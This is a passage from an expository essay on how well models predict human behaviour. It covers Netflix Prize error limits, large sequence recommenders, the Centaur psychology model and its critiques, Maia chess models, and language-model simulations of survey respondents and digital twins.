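The team's earlier prize-winning entries already combined more than 100 sets of predictions, most of them from versions of matrix factorisation. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) lists better "baseline predictors" among the final additions. These are the parts of the formula that account for a film's general popularity and how generously a person rates, so some of the late progress came from modelling how people use the rating scale rather than from learning more about their tastes.

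### When people disagree with themselves

Some of the remaining error came from the ratings themselves. A person who gives a film four stars today may give it three next month without rewatching it. To study this inconsistency, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver asked people to rate the same films more than once (*I Like It... I Like It Not*, 2009). In a follow-up, *Rate it again* (2009), Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues describe the inconsistency as large enough to make predictions less accurate, and propose using repeated ratings to clean the data. According to a patent document at the European Patent Office that draws on the first study, cleaner ratings can reduce error about as much as better algorithms do.

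Repeated ratings also give an estimate of the best attainable error. Suppose that each rating is a person's settled opinion plus a passing error, and that the errors on two occasions are independent and equally large on average. Subtracting one rating from the other removes the opinion and leaves the two errors, so

average squared gap between the ratings = 2 × average squared error of one rating

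If the root-mean-square gap were 0.7 stars, the average squared gap would be 0.49, and the squared error of one rating would be half that, 0.245. Even a model that predicted everyone's settled opinion exactly would then miss their ratings by about 0.5 stars. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, which describes a similar study on a commercial film-recommendation site, calls this limit the "magic barrier".

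The barrier changes how good the Netflix winners look. If customers had been as inconsistent as in this invented example, the winning model's completeness would have been at least

(1.05² − 0.8567²) / (1.05² − 0.245) ≈ 43%

compared with 33% if a perfect score had been possible. It would be higher still if a person's past ratings didn't fully reveal their settled opinions, as is likely.

The estimate depends on what happens between the two ratings. People who remember their first answer and repeat it seem more consistent than they are. If people have changed their minds, the method counts the change as noise. Like any irreducible error, the barrier also depends on the information available. If people rate films more harshly when they are tired, a system that could detect tiredness could reduce its error below the barrier.

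### Histories that work like text

Current recommenders learn mainly from what people do, such as watching, skipping and buying, and many now process a person's history much as a language model processes a sentence. Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, built an influential model of this kind at Meta. A language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it. Their model arranges a history as an alternating sequence of items and actions. For example:

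bread lesson, watched; celebrity quarrel, skipped; sourdough lesson, ?

The model first picks candidates from a huge catalogue by predicting which item the person will engage with next. It then ranks the videos by predicting the missing action.

Older models used thousands of features that engineers designed by hand, such as how often a person had clicked on videos about a topic. A sequence model can derive many of these from the raw history, but its output has to reflect how many times an action was repeated. In most language models, the weights given to earlier entries must add up to one, so ten relevant videos can have much the same effect as one. Zhai and colleagues removed this restriction because the number of related actions indicates how strong an interest is. In a test on artificial data, the share of cases in which the model ranked the right item in its top ten rose from 6.2% to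 8.9%.

Their tests on Meta's own data show how much accurate recommendations depend on data about behaviour. A version that used only the content of the items included the right one in its top hundred guesses 11.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for the older production model and 36.9% for the full sequence model. Even the full model left out the right item 63% of the time.

They also found that histories are repetitive. During training, they could remove between 64% and 84% of the entries in long histories, and normalised entropy rose by no more than 0.002. That is a small rise, but not quite negligible, since they regard a change of 0.001 as significant. Other results also suggest that each additional past action adds less. *COFFEE* (2026), a study of advertising models, found that the gains from longer histories grew more slowly beyond about 1,000 events. *Massive Memorization with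 Hundreds of Trillions of Parameters* reports that histories of 10,000 to 100,000 items generally improve predictions further, but require a lot of computation.

*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix system that writes out members' viewing histories in words and gives them to a large language model, which scores every title in the catalogue. The text describes long plays and thumbs-up ratings in detail, leaves out very short plays, and summarises binges. This selection reduced the text to about a third of its original length with almost no loss in ranking quality. In a live test, the model significantly outperformed Netflix's existing ranker, although it had used far fewer labelled examples in its final stage of training.

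### What larger models gain

Larger sequence models predict better, and the improvement is fairly regular. Zhai and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power added about 4.5 percentage points to the share of cases in which the model ranked the right item in its top hundred. That rate of improvement can't continue indefinitely, because the share can't exceed 100%.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, includes a curve that levels off. The models represent each video by three codes, and the loss is the average log loss for predicting them. It fell from 3.57 for a model with 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 3.27 with one billion and 3.19 with eight billion. For a model with N parameters, the fitted curve is

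loss ≈ 3.13 + 3660 / N^0.489

According to this formula, each doubling in size removes about 29% of the remaining distance to 3.13. Every model was trained on the same amount of data, so this figure includes errors that more data might remove. The models were also predicting the next video that Kuaishou showed to a person, which depends partly on the company's earlier recommender. For both reasons, 3.13 should not be treated as the irreducible error in predicting Kuaishou's viewers.

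Similar curves appear in other systems. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) tested more than 40 changes to recommendation models, and each time the results closely fitted a power law, the type of curve in the OneRec-V2 formula. *LLaTTE* (2026), a study of Meta's advertising models, found that larger models needed information about the meaning of items to benefit fully from their size. *OneLive* (2026), on Kuaishou's live streams, again found diminishing returns from increasing model size.

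In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, Brüel Gabrielsson (2026) trained about 600 models on retail data and found that a lower training loss did not always mean a better ranking of the full catalogue. The best way to allocate a computing budget also depended on the score used to judge the models.

Companies therefore run live A/B tests. The first *OneRec* paper (2025) reports that a model with 0.1 billion parameters increased total watch time by 0.57% over Kuaishou's existing system, and one with a billion parameters increased it by 1.21%. Further training on estimates of viewers' preferences raised the gain to 1.68%. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a later version, which Kuaishou tested on its Brazilian app, Kwai. The table shows what these and other tests measured. Where there are two figures, the second is for Kuaishou Lite, a separate version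 of the Kuaishou app.

| Test | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues, Meta | Main engagement action | +12.4% |
| Zhai and colleagues, Meta | Main consumption action | +4.4% |
| *LLaTTE*, Facebook | Conversions, such as purchases, from advertisements | +4.3% |
| *OneRec*, Kuaishou | Total watch time | +1.68% |
| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, Kuaishou | Time in the app | +0.47%, +0.74% |
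| *OneLive*, Kuaishou | Watch time | +0.58%, +0.41% |
| *Multi-Decoder OneRec*, Kwai | Usage time per device | +0.37% |

The figures can't be used to rank the systems, because each test had a different starting point and several used different measures. Zhai and colleagues don't say which actions their figures measure. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) treats even a 0.1% increase in time spent as significant on apps with 400 million daily users, so the gains at Kuaishou may matter more than their size suggests. All these measures record use of a service or responses to advertisements, which may differ from what users value.

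### Where the regularities fail

A model has no history from which to learn what a new user tends to repeat or which other users they resemble. Matrix factorisation therefore predicts that the new user will give each film its average rating. Nina's feed would similarly have started with the celebrity quarrel. Koren and colleagues suggest using other information, such as browsing history, age group or postcode, until the person has rated enough films.

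New items have the same problem, and a recommender can make it worse by favouring items with a proven record. When Kuaishou sent all the requests in one test group to OneRec-V2, comments rose by 29% on its main app, but views of "cold-start" videos, those with little history, fell by 45%. One remedy is to reserve some places for new videos, as *Multi-Decoder OneRec* does through a separate component with its own quota. The cold-start measure rose by 2.09% in its test. McMahan and colleagues note that advertising systems must also sometimes show advertisements they have little data on.

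Shared accounts break the assumption that a history belongs to one person. If Nina watches baking videos and her brother watches boxing on the same account, a model may wrongly predict that each has a moderate interest in both. The time of day can help the model tell them apart if they watch at different hours. Koren and colleagues mention that the person giving a household's ratings can also change over time, so that the account's ratings seem to become more or less generous.

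Tastes also change, so someone who loved psychological thrillers may prefer crime dramas a year later. Koren and colleagues made their predictions noticeably more accurate by letting a person's tastes, how generously they rate films, and each film's popularity vary over time. Netflix's new model uses more detail about recent viewing than about older viewing, and Li and colleagues frequently retrain its final stage to follow members' latest interests. But a model can only detect a change after the person has started to act differently.

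Models can learn little from rare actions. Brüel Gabrielsson's retail data covered about 100 million distinct actions, such as viewing or buying a particular product, and many of them occurred only once or twice. In some models at Google, half of the distinct features appeared only once among billions of examples. McMahan and colleagues considered such features useless for prediction.

For some purchases, repetition is misleading. A person who spent a week looking at fridges and then bought one has a history full of fridges, but probably doesn't need another. A sequence model can learn this from other customers who stopped looking at fridges after buying one. But it needs enough fridge buyers in its data and a record of this person's purchase, which it won't have if they bought the fridge from a different shop.

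## How well models predict choices in experiments and games

A feed's records cover only the items the company chose to show. In an experiment, researchers choose the options and can offer the same ones to many people, which makes it easier to see what a model has learned about choice and what it has missed.

### Thirteen thousand gambles

Prospect theory did well in the Zurich experiment, but students there valued only 50 lotteries, one at a time. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected people's choices between gambles in about 13,000 problems. This dataset, choices13k, was large enough to train a neural network and compare the network with existing theories.

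According to Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, the network reproduced the S-shaped curve of prospect theory, in which each extra pound won or lost matters less as a person's gains or losses grow. It also captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed, including an effect of context.

Prospect theory works out a value for each gamble separately and then compares the values. An even chance of winning £40 is therefore worth the same whether the alternative is a sure £18 or a small chance of £200. The network's predictions suggest instead that the value people put on a gamble depends partly on what they are comparing it with. If so, a measure of someone's appetite for risk based on one set of gambles may not apply to another. The Zurich experiment could hardly have revealed this, because the students never chose between two lotteries.

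### Centaur

A network trained on gambles can't predict how people memorise letters or learn which slot machine pays best. Centaur is an attempt at one model for all such tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, and describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

Researchers assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote every session as a text containing the instructions, what the person saw on each trial, which key they pressed and what they won or lost. For example, the text from one experiment records that a person chose a certain three points over an 80% chance of four.

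The researchers then fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further on these texts. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They adjusted the new parameters to predict people's responses, ignoring errors in predicting the rest of the text. Training took about five days on a single chip.

For the main test, Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants in each experiment. The model received a person's session up to a given trial and predicted their next choice. The score was the average log loss, which converts into a more intuitive number:

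typical probability given to the actual choice = e^(−average log loss)

(This is a geometric mean, so a few very confident mistakes lower it a lot.) The table shows the result and three further tests on experiments that were not in the training data. Each cell gives the loss, then the typical probability.

| Test | Centaur | Specialised model | Llama without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44, 64% | 0.56, 57% | 0.58, 56% |
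| New cover story | 0.51, 60% | 0.61, 54% | 0.63, 53% |
| Third option | 0.42, 66% | 0.98, 38% | 0.62, 54% |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65, 19% | none | 1.92, 15% |

In all but one of the familiar experiments, Centaur beat the specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The improvement from 57% to 64% is substantial by the standards of the field, but people's single choices remain hard to predict, given that guessing between two options would already give 50%.

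Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that Centaur predicts behaviour with "up to 64% accuracy". That figure comes from a test in which Centaur had to anticipate other players' moves in economic games. It was right 64% of the time about human players and 35% of the time about artificial ones, much as people had been in the original study. The 64% in the table comes from a different test and is not an accuracy.

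The comparison with the specialised models was also somewhat uneven. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such a model to each participant. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody, so a specialised model couldn't allow for one person learning more slowly than another, whereas Centaur could pick this up from earlier in the session.

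### New stories, new options and new subjects

The three further tests differ increasingly from the training data. In the first, participants made the same two-stage decision as in a Psych-101 experiment, but the story was about magic carpets instead of spaceships. Centaur's lead over the other models was nearly as large as on familiar experiments.

The second test added a third option to a game with two slot machines. Centaur did very well, although Psych-101 contains games with more than three options, so the change was smaller than it sounds. The specialised model did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The researchers gave it no data from the new game, so its parameters came from the two-machine game.

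For the third test, Binz and colleagues used questions based on the American law school admission test. They had kept all studies of logical reasoning out of Psych-101. Fine-tuning still raised the typical probability, but only from 15% to 19%. They also tried six other unfamiliar experiments, including one on moral dilemmas. Centaur predicted better than Llama in all six, though in one the difference could easily have been chance.

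### Above the noise ceiling

A noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach, much like the best achievable error in a completeness calculation. The ceiling is hard to estimate for most experiments in Psych-101 because each trial depends on earlier ones, so Binz and colleagues estimated it for only two experiments, choices13k and a study of choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones.

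Centaur scored well above the ceiling in both. This is possible because the estimate of the ceiling treats each answer separately, while Centaur also had the person's previous answers.

When the researchers made Centaur predict each answer without the earlier ones, its score fell to roughly half of the ceiling, about the same as the specialised models. So in these two experiments, Centaur's advantage came from having the person's earlier answers. Its general account of how people weigh risks or delays was no better than that of existing theories.

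### Does Centaur use the instructions?

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat specialised models on some tasks without any description of the task. When they removed the history of choices, it did worse than the specialised models on some other tasks. Centaur may therefore mostly continue patterns in people's key presses.

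Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best and altered the texts in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of each trial.
- They deleted everything except the sequence of keys.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text contained.

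Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions, and on two of the four when it was given only the keys people pressed. When told to output J, it still predicted people's real choices, and did so better than the specialised models on every task. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

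The test with the letter J is weaker evidence than it seems. In one of the tasks, a gardening game, participants pressed one key to plant a tree and another to reject it. Below the false instruction, the text still showed a real participant using both keys. Anyone asked to predict that participant's next move would be right to disregard an instruction the participant had plainly not followed. Centaur was trained to predict people, and following the instruction would have made its predictions worse.

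The test with only the keys is more informative because it shows how well a model can predict choices from habits such as repeating or alternating. But Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version in all four tasks, so it was using more than these habits. Live Science misquotes the instruction as "Please choose option A". It also quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks that the wider research programme has not been refuted but that Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof. Centaur's creators did not answer Live Science's questions before publication.

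Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101 in the same way. Across 27 experiments, they kept participants' choices but replaced the details of what participants saw and won with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training, so choices alone can't account for the models' performance.

The figure may overstate how much the models relied on the missing details. They did worse than chance on the altered texts, whereas a model that had only lost information should have done about as well as guessing, so part of the drop probably came from the strangeness of the texts. Oh and Gobet's other test avoids this problem by shuffling the order of trials. Shuffling made a difference only where each trial depended on previous responses, as expected if the models use the structure of the task.

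### Failures outside the training data

Testing a model on randomly held-out cases can miss a more serious weakness. In *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) examined a common method in which a small language model turns a text into a list of numbers and a regression predicts behaviour from them. They applied it to people's ratings of how severe 777 diseases were, based on written descriptions.

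With a random third of the diseases held out, the predictions correlated at about 0.7 with the real ratings. When Schlegelmilch and Dome held out the most severe or the mildest third instead, the predictions were badly wrong and sometimes reversed the trend. A regression trained without severe diseases has no high ratings to learn from, so it rates a severe disease like the training diseases with the most similar descriptions.

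A model can appear to have knowledge when it is only using an accidental pattern in the data. In one test, researchers used brain scans of people making 150 choices and gave the model only the number of each trial, in sentences such as "This is trial 1". On randomly held-out trials, the model's predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.6 with brain activity. Activity in neighbouring trials tends to be similar, so the model could predict the held-out trials without any information about the choices. The correlation disappeared when the held-out trials lay outside the range of activity in the training data.

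These results don't show that Centaur fails in the same way, since Schlegelmilch and Dome tested much smaller models and a different method. Leaving out all the extreme cases is also a very hard test. But it resembles predicting behaviour in conditions that nobody has yet tried, and a good score on random held-out cases is weak evidence that a model can do this.

### Predicting a choice and simulating a person

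Researchers would like to try out experiments on simulated participants before paying real ones. To simulate a participant, a model has to generate a whole session, using its own earlier choices as the history. Namazova and colleagues explain why good predictions don't guarantee good simulations. Suppose a player uses one slot machine for 50 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and uses another for the next 50. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a simulated player following that rule would never switch machines.

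In one test, Centaur played a game with two machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the odds swapping after 50 rounds. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly towards the machine that now paid out more often, and in some runs it never changed machines. Llama without the training on Psych-101 predicted individual choices less well but switched more realistically. The comparison data came from a simple learning model, so these results aren't direct evidence of a difference from people.

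Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on human data from a second game, in which players choose between two machines and have either one or six free choices. People with six choices explore more at first, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but when playing the game itself, it did not explore more at first with six choices.

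Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite for the same game. In their simulations, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much. The studies used different measures, which may explain some of the disagreement. Their test for equal earnings was also lenient, since it allowed a gap of three points either way, slightly more than the standard deviation among people. Players can earn similar amounts while playing quite differently, so Namazova and colleagues' measure is more demanding.

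### Prediction and explanation

Even a perfect simulation might not explain anything. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A theory of the mind explains behaviour by describing the mechanisms that produce it.
2. Such a theory rules some behaviour out. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones.
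3. Centaur describes no mental mechanisms, and the same training could fit it to almost any regular data, including data that no human would produce.
4. So neither its successes nor its failures would tell us much about how people think.

*Centaur: A model without a theory*, a commentary by Bowers and colleagues (2025), adds that Centaur lacks basic human limits and so behaves very implausibly when given absurd instructions. Centaur predicts artificial players poorly, which shows that this model learned about people. That doesn't answer the third point, which is about what the method could have learned from other data.

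Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, go further and deny that Centaur does 160 different tasks. They argue that its only task is to read the beginning of a story about a participant and predict how it continues. This is a fair description of the model, but the conclusion depends on defining a task to include the procedure used to carry it out. By that definition, anything that always uses the same procedure has only one task, however varied the behaviour it predicts.

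Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, report that language models with no special training on the magic-carpet type of decision came close to Centaur's fit once they were given a description of the decision's structure. Some of the differences in fit were not statistically significant. Because different methods can produce similar results, a close match to behaviour can't show that Centaur works as people do.

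Binz and colleagues' best reply is a case study in which prediction helped explain people's choices. Participants chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to generate a possible explanation: people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. On a measure that penalises poor fit and complexity, where lower is better, this strategy scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

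The gap meant the strategy failed to capture some predictable behaviour. The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the strategy did not. In all of them, people had taken the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. A revised theory, in which people weigh both considerations together, scored 71.7 and can be written in one line.

Centaur itself explains nothing here, as Orr and colleagues rightly say, but the researchers used it to find where their theory fell short, in a dataset with fewer than 100 participants, far too few to train a separate network. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models in this more modest way, to estimate how much behaviour is predictable and therefore how much a theory has left to explain.

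### Larger datasets and smaller models

Many of Centaur's creators have since helped to build a larger collection, Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used it in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* to test Centaur on experiments outside its training data. Fine-tuning improved the predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, a modest gain that still counters the suspicion that Centaur had only memorised patterns specific to Psych-101.

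They also found that language models predict people worse after being trained as useful assistants. The loss was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason, but it has grown with newer Qwen models. A likely reason is that this training rewards correct answers, while people often make mistakes. The most capable assistant may therefore not be the best model for predicting what people will do.

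Model size seems to make little difference to how well models predict choices in familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models on Psych-101, and one with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur, which has over a hundred times as many. Across eight of the models, the typical probability given to people's choices ranged only from 58% to 60%. On 18 new experiments, it ranged from 36% to 45%, and larger models did better. Each doubling of the training data from the same experiments helped less than the last, so adding a wider variety of experiments would probably help more than adding participants.

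*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) describes a collection of 2.9 million responses from 210 social science studies, most of which had about 1,900 participants. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) holds out entire studies for testing instead of a share of the participants in each, which is a stricter test of whether a model generalises to new conditions.

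### Chess

Games provide much more data than most experiments. Oh and Gobet mention a network trained on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of four-in-a-row, which exposed systematic failures in an existing theory of how people plan ahead. Even larger records exist for chess, and chess programs play far better than any human, so researchers can compare predicting a person's move with finding the best one.

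McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained the Maia neural networks on chess games from the website Lichess. They trained each version on games by players at one skill level to predict the move a person had made, good or bad. Maia predicted the actual move about 46% to 52% of the time, depending on the version and the players. Stockfish, a much stronger program designed to find the best move, matched people's moves only about 33% to 41% of the time.

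Maia predicts half of moves correctly, which is not directly comparable with Centaur's 64% because the two numbers measure different things. Chess moves are also hard to predict because a player often has 30 or more legal options. Each version of Maia predicts best for players near the level it trained on, which means it has learned that level's typical mistakes as well as its good moves.

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) took Maia, a model that predicts human chess moves, and trained it further on the games of one player at a time. With thousands of games from a player, this raised the share of that player's moves that Maia predicted correctly by roughly four to five percentage points. The gain is large enough for the models to help identify who played a set of games, but small for so much data about one person. Most of Maia's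 accuracy comes from the position on the board and the player's skill level, which many other players share.

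## Predicting group averages and predicting individuals

The average behaviour of a large group is much easier to predict than the behaviour of one member. A person's answer to a question depends partly on things researchers can't see, such as a bad night's sleep or a recent argument. These influences largely cancel out in an average over many people. If individual answers have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of σ, the average answer of n people typically differs by only σ/√n from the average for an unlimited number of similar people.

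Suppose a short film about blood donation raises people's questionnaire scores for willingness to donate by 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers test the film on 1,000 people, showing it to half of them. Between two groups of 500, chance alone typically produces a gap of √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.063 standard deviations. The film's effect is about three times as large, so the researchers can be fairly sure that it works.

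For any one viewer, the film changes little. If scores follow a bell curve, 58% of people who have seen it score above the median for people who haven't, compared with 50% of those who haven't. Predicting that a particular viewer will score above that median is therefore wrong 42% of the time. Knowing who saw the film gives an R-squared of only 0.01.

### One act or many

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem, where the average is over many acts by one person instead of over many people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed studies that compared people's scores on personality tests with what they did in particular situations. The correlations rarely exceeded about 0.3. A correlation of 1 means one measure predicts the other perfectly along a straight line, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. R-squared is the square of the correlation,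 so 0.3 corresponds to 9%. Mischel argued that broad traits such as conscientiousness were therefore a poor guide to what a person would do, and that psychologists should pay more attention to situations.

Seymour Epstein replied in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that a single act is too unreliable a measure to test a trait with, much as a single question would be too unreliable for an exam. He had people record their feelings and behaviour daily. One day's record said little about another's, but averages over many days were much more consistent. If any two days correlate at r, and whatever is peculiar to each day is independent, then

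correlation between two averages of k days = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If people's talkativeness on one day correlates at 0.2 with their talkativeness on another, their averages over two separate fortnights correlate at about 0.78. But a fortnight's average correlates at only 0.39 with talkativeness on a single further day. Epstein could therefore be optimistic about predicting averages without contradicting Mischel's pessimism about predicting single acts.

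Averaging did not settle the whole dispute. In 1982 Mischel and Philip Peake published a study of college students which found that particular conscientious habits were stable over time, but different kinds of conscientious behaviour were only weakly related. A student who was reliably punctual might still be untidy. Past punctuality therefore predicts future punctuality better than a general conscientiousness score does.

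### Forecasting the results of experiments

Because experiments usually report averages, a model may predict their results well even if it predicts individuals badly. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, tested this on 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. They asked GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would after seeing each version of the experimental material. They took the difference between the average simulated answers as the predicted effect, and compared predicted and real effects in 469 cases.

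The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. An earlier version of the study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data. This is good evidence that the model was doing more than recalling results, although a new study can still resemble many published ones.

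Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their sizes wrong. If every prediction were double the real effect, the correlation would still be 1. GPT-4's predictions were about twice as large as the real effects, according to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley. This matters when researchers use predictions to decide how many people to recruit. To have an 80% chance of detecting the blood donation film's effect of 0.2 standard deviations, they need about 390 people in each group. If a model predicted 0.4, they would recruit about 100 in each group and have only a 29% chance of detecting the real effect.

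The correlations were also lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments at once. One likely reason is that the treatments in a megastudy often have similar effects, which makes them harder to rank. The correlations were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts, and Bickley adds that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. GPT-4 could also help identify which social media posts would most reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine, so its ability to rank messages is useful to propagandists.

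Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, found a similar pattern when they used GPT-4 to repeat 154 published experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects, but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. The original effect size fell within GPT-4's margin of error only 19% of the time, and most of GPT-4's effects were too large. GPT-4 also often found effects where the original studies had found none. This makes the 76% less impressive, because a tool that finds an effect nearly everywhere will reproduce many real ones.

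### Errors that don't cancel

Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the predictions share. If a language model overstates how much people trust their neighbours, the average of a thousand simulated people will be too high by the same amount. This is less of a problem when predicting an experimental effect than when predicting a poll result, because an error that is equal in both experimental groups disappears when researchers subtract one average from the other.

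*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. When the models were asked to answer as members of a particular group, such as people with low incomes, they were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group. They exaggerated group differences on some topics and shrank them on others, so no single correction would fix the errors. The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

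The purpose of a poll partly determines whether such errors rule out simulating it. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, separates forecasting an election from measuring what people think today. A forecaster doesn't have to talk to voters, and the vote count will show whether the forecast was right. But a simulated measurement of current opinion can be checked only by asking real people.

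### A thousand simulated interviewees

To simulate particular people, researchers have to give the model information about each one. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 1,052 American adults. Each spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer, which asked for their life story and their views on social issues. They also answered surveys, played economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. The researchers then gave a language model one person's interview and had it predict that person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They removed questions that closely matched something in the interview.

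Two weeks later, participants answered the same questions again and matched their earlier answers about 80% of the time. The study's best-known result, the 85% accuracy reported in 2024, is the simulations' raw accuracy divided by this consistency rate. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reported the raw figures in the table. The last column divides them by the participants' consistency, 79.5%.

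| Basis of the prediction | Raw accuracy | Divided by consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The division raises every method's score, including those of methods that use no information about the person. Always giving the most common answer, for example, scores 75%. A fairer measure uses that rule as the baseline. Predictions based on the interview then cover half the distance between the baseline and people's own consistency, those based on the interview and survey answers together cover two-thirds, and those based on demographics cover 5%.

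Even this is not quite completeness, because a very good model could beat 79.5%. As with repeated film ratings, both of a person's answers contain passing errors, while a model that predicted their usual answer would be affected only by the error in the answer it was compared with. Suppose all the questions were yes-or-no and people gave their usual answer with the same probability each time. A consistency of 79.5% would then mean they gave it about 88% of the time, so the best model could reach about 88%. Against that limit, the best simulation captured a little under half of the achievable improvement.

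Personal information clearly helped, and Park and colleagues offer some evidence of how. For about one question in ten, participants had stated the answer outright in the interview, and for about four in ten they had given some basis for inferring it. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Accuracy was 69.4% with the full interview and fell only to 67.1% when a random 80% of each interview was deleted. With a bullet-point summary in place of the interview, it was 68.7%, so the model relied mainly on what people said rather than how they said it.

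The economic games are a harder test, since people's choices affected how much they earned. The interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions in these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the most information missed people's choices by an average of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for demographics and 0.28 for a rule that predicted the sample average. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their earlier ones by 0.21, so the predictions had room to improve.

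The simulations also exaggerated the effects in the five experiments, typically by a factor of 8.2 when based on demographics and 4.9 when based on the interview and survey answers. Researchers therefore can't correct simulated effects by halving them all.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model given data about one person so that it can answer as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) tested twins of 1,784 Americans. Each twin received its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

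Accuracy in this study is one minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers than other twins.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
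|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (language model) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full history | 0.748 | 0.197 |

On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 means an average error of 1.5 points. The hundreds of extra answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, which could easily be chance. They improved the correlation more, but at 0.197 it is still low.

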